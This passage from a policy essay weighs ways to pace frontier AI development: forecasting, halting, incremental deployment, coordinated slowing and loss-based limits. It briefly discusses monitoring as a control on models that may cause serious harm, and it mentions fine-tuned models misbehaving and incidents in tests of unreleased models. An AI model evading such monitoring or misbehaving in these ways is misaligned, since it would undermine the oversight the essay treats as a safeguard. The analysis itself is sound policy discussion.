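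Monitoring can partly make up for a poor forecast. Suppose the chance of crossing a threshold is 24%, and a model that crosses it has a 5% chance of doing serious harm before anyone stops it. The overall risk of serious harm is then 1.2%. Halving the forecast error lowers that risk to about 0.4%, while monitoring that reduces the 5% to 1% lowers it to 0.24%. The second figure assumes that the monitoring still works on a model more capable than expected.

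Whether harm can be undone depends partly on how the developer releases the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose parameters anyone can download. According to the Russian news site Rambler, Sam Altman gave this reason in July 2025 when OpenAI postponed an open model for more safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* describes how people discovered, after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate. Theft has the same effect as an open release, which supports Anthropic's decision to secure its computers first. Some harms, such as deaths, are irreversible however the developer released the model.

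The claim that waiting improves a forecast is the weakest as a general rule, because time helps only if somebody uses it to run experiments, and the experiments need suitable models. Ball (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei thinks the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause came too early. The models of that time couldn't act as coherent agents, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On this view, a pause is most informative when models are capable enough to show the problem but not yet to cause a disaster. Developers would need a good forecast to know when that is.

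The four claims can all be true of a particular project. A developer about to start a large training run close to a threshold, with weak monitoring, poorly secured parameters and smaller, cheaper experiments still to do, has a good reason to wait. Extending the argument to every developer requires further claims about what competitors would do and how long the wait would have to be.

### Halting until outcomes can be foreseen

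In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international agreement to stop the development of superhuman AI. They want this because they think that training shapes a system's aims only loosely, that nearly all the aims that could result would conflict with human survival, and that people would not get a second attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares can claim both that such a system is unpredictable and that it will kill everyone, despite the common objection that these claims conflict. An observer can likewise expect a strong chess player to win without knowing which moves they will play. But Yudkowsky and Soares do need to show that training typically produces harmful aims, and the experiments on dispositions don't establish this. The experiments show that training often has unintended effects, but also that developers can partly foresee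 and reduce some of them.

Lifland also wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, but as part of a negotiation. He thinks the US should use the pause to show China it is serious and then seek an agreement to slow down together. If that fails, he thinks the US should resume development as slowly as it can without losing to China. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the US lead.

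Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that it can be built safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks powerful AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if it couldn't. The promise to stop would mean more if Anthropic named results that would change its mind. The worry about authoritarian states is an argument against stopping unilaterally, but it has much less force against a halt that includes them.

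### Continuing in small steps

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did. Organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which gives people time to learn from limited uses and correct what goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rather make society more resilient than restrict who may develop powerful models. If they are right, an inaccurate forecast matters less, because each stage of adoption provides new evidence before the next begins.

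Proceeding in small steps works well if each step has small effects. But a small change in compute or training data can produce a large change in behaviour, as in the experiments where narrow fine-tuning made models misbehave on unrelated subjects. Slow adoption by customers also doesn't protect against harm during training, before any customer has the model. Some of the 2026 incidents happened in tests of unreleased models, so a developer who follows this approach has to apply it inside the company too, giving a new model more access only after it has done well with less.

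Down To Earth's *Cyber attacks?* suggests a way to prepare for giving an agent more freedom without predicting exactly what it will do. Before each step, the developers write down what the agent can reach, what it can change, and how they would find out in time if one of their assumptions failed. This can prepare them even for unlikely actions, but only those that somebody has thought of.

### Coordinated slowing

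In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed three steps, which Mint summarises in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek verifiable cooperation with authoritarian states. The time gained would go to alignment, testing, better operations and research on what happens inside models.

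Coordination addresses the main drawback of stopping alone, which is that rivals get ahead, but it requires some agreement between governments. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, Amodei himself considered a global agreement unlikely. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown and that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

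So far, the companies have each decided separately to pause. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs to slow down in a way that outsiders can predict and verify. In his second essay, in November, Amodei takes a step in this direction by calling for a law that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's own rule covers a much shorter period, 14 days, and the company decides which research counts as safety work.

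Amodei also wants governments to be able to block a model that reaches a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports giving them that power but would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research. Officials can measure compute more easily than judge a disputed safety case, although a compute limit applies equally to well-secured and careless projects.

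OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed another measure on 22 November. Developers would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not go beyond them until they had achieved a stated advance in monitoring. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives the figures he published for OpenAI's own code, which we can convert into the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token:

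| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to solve open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects major new capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Developers can forecast loss better than almost anything else about a model, so a limit based on it would need only a small safety margin. But Pachocki does not know which capabilities the next range would bring, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). A developer might accurately predict when a model would reach the limit but have little idea what it could do at that point. Companies also measure loss on different data, and a model that reasons at length can become more capable without its loss falling.

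According to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026), Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date. To turn the proposal into a stopping rule, the companies would have to choose a common set of text, a numerical limit, and the monitoring result that would let them continue, all before any of them had a model close to the limit.
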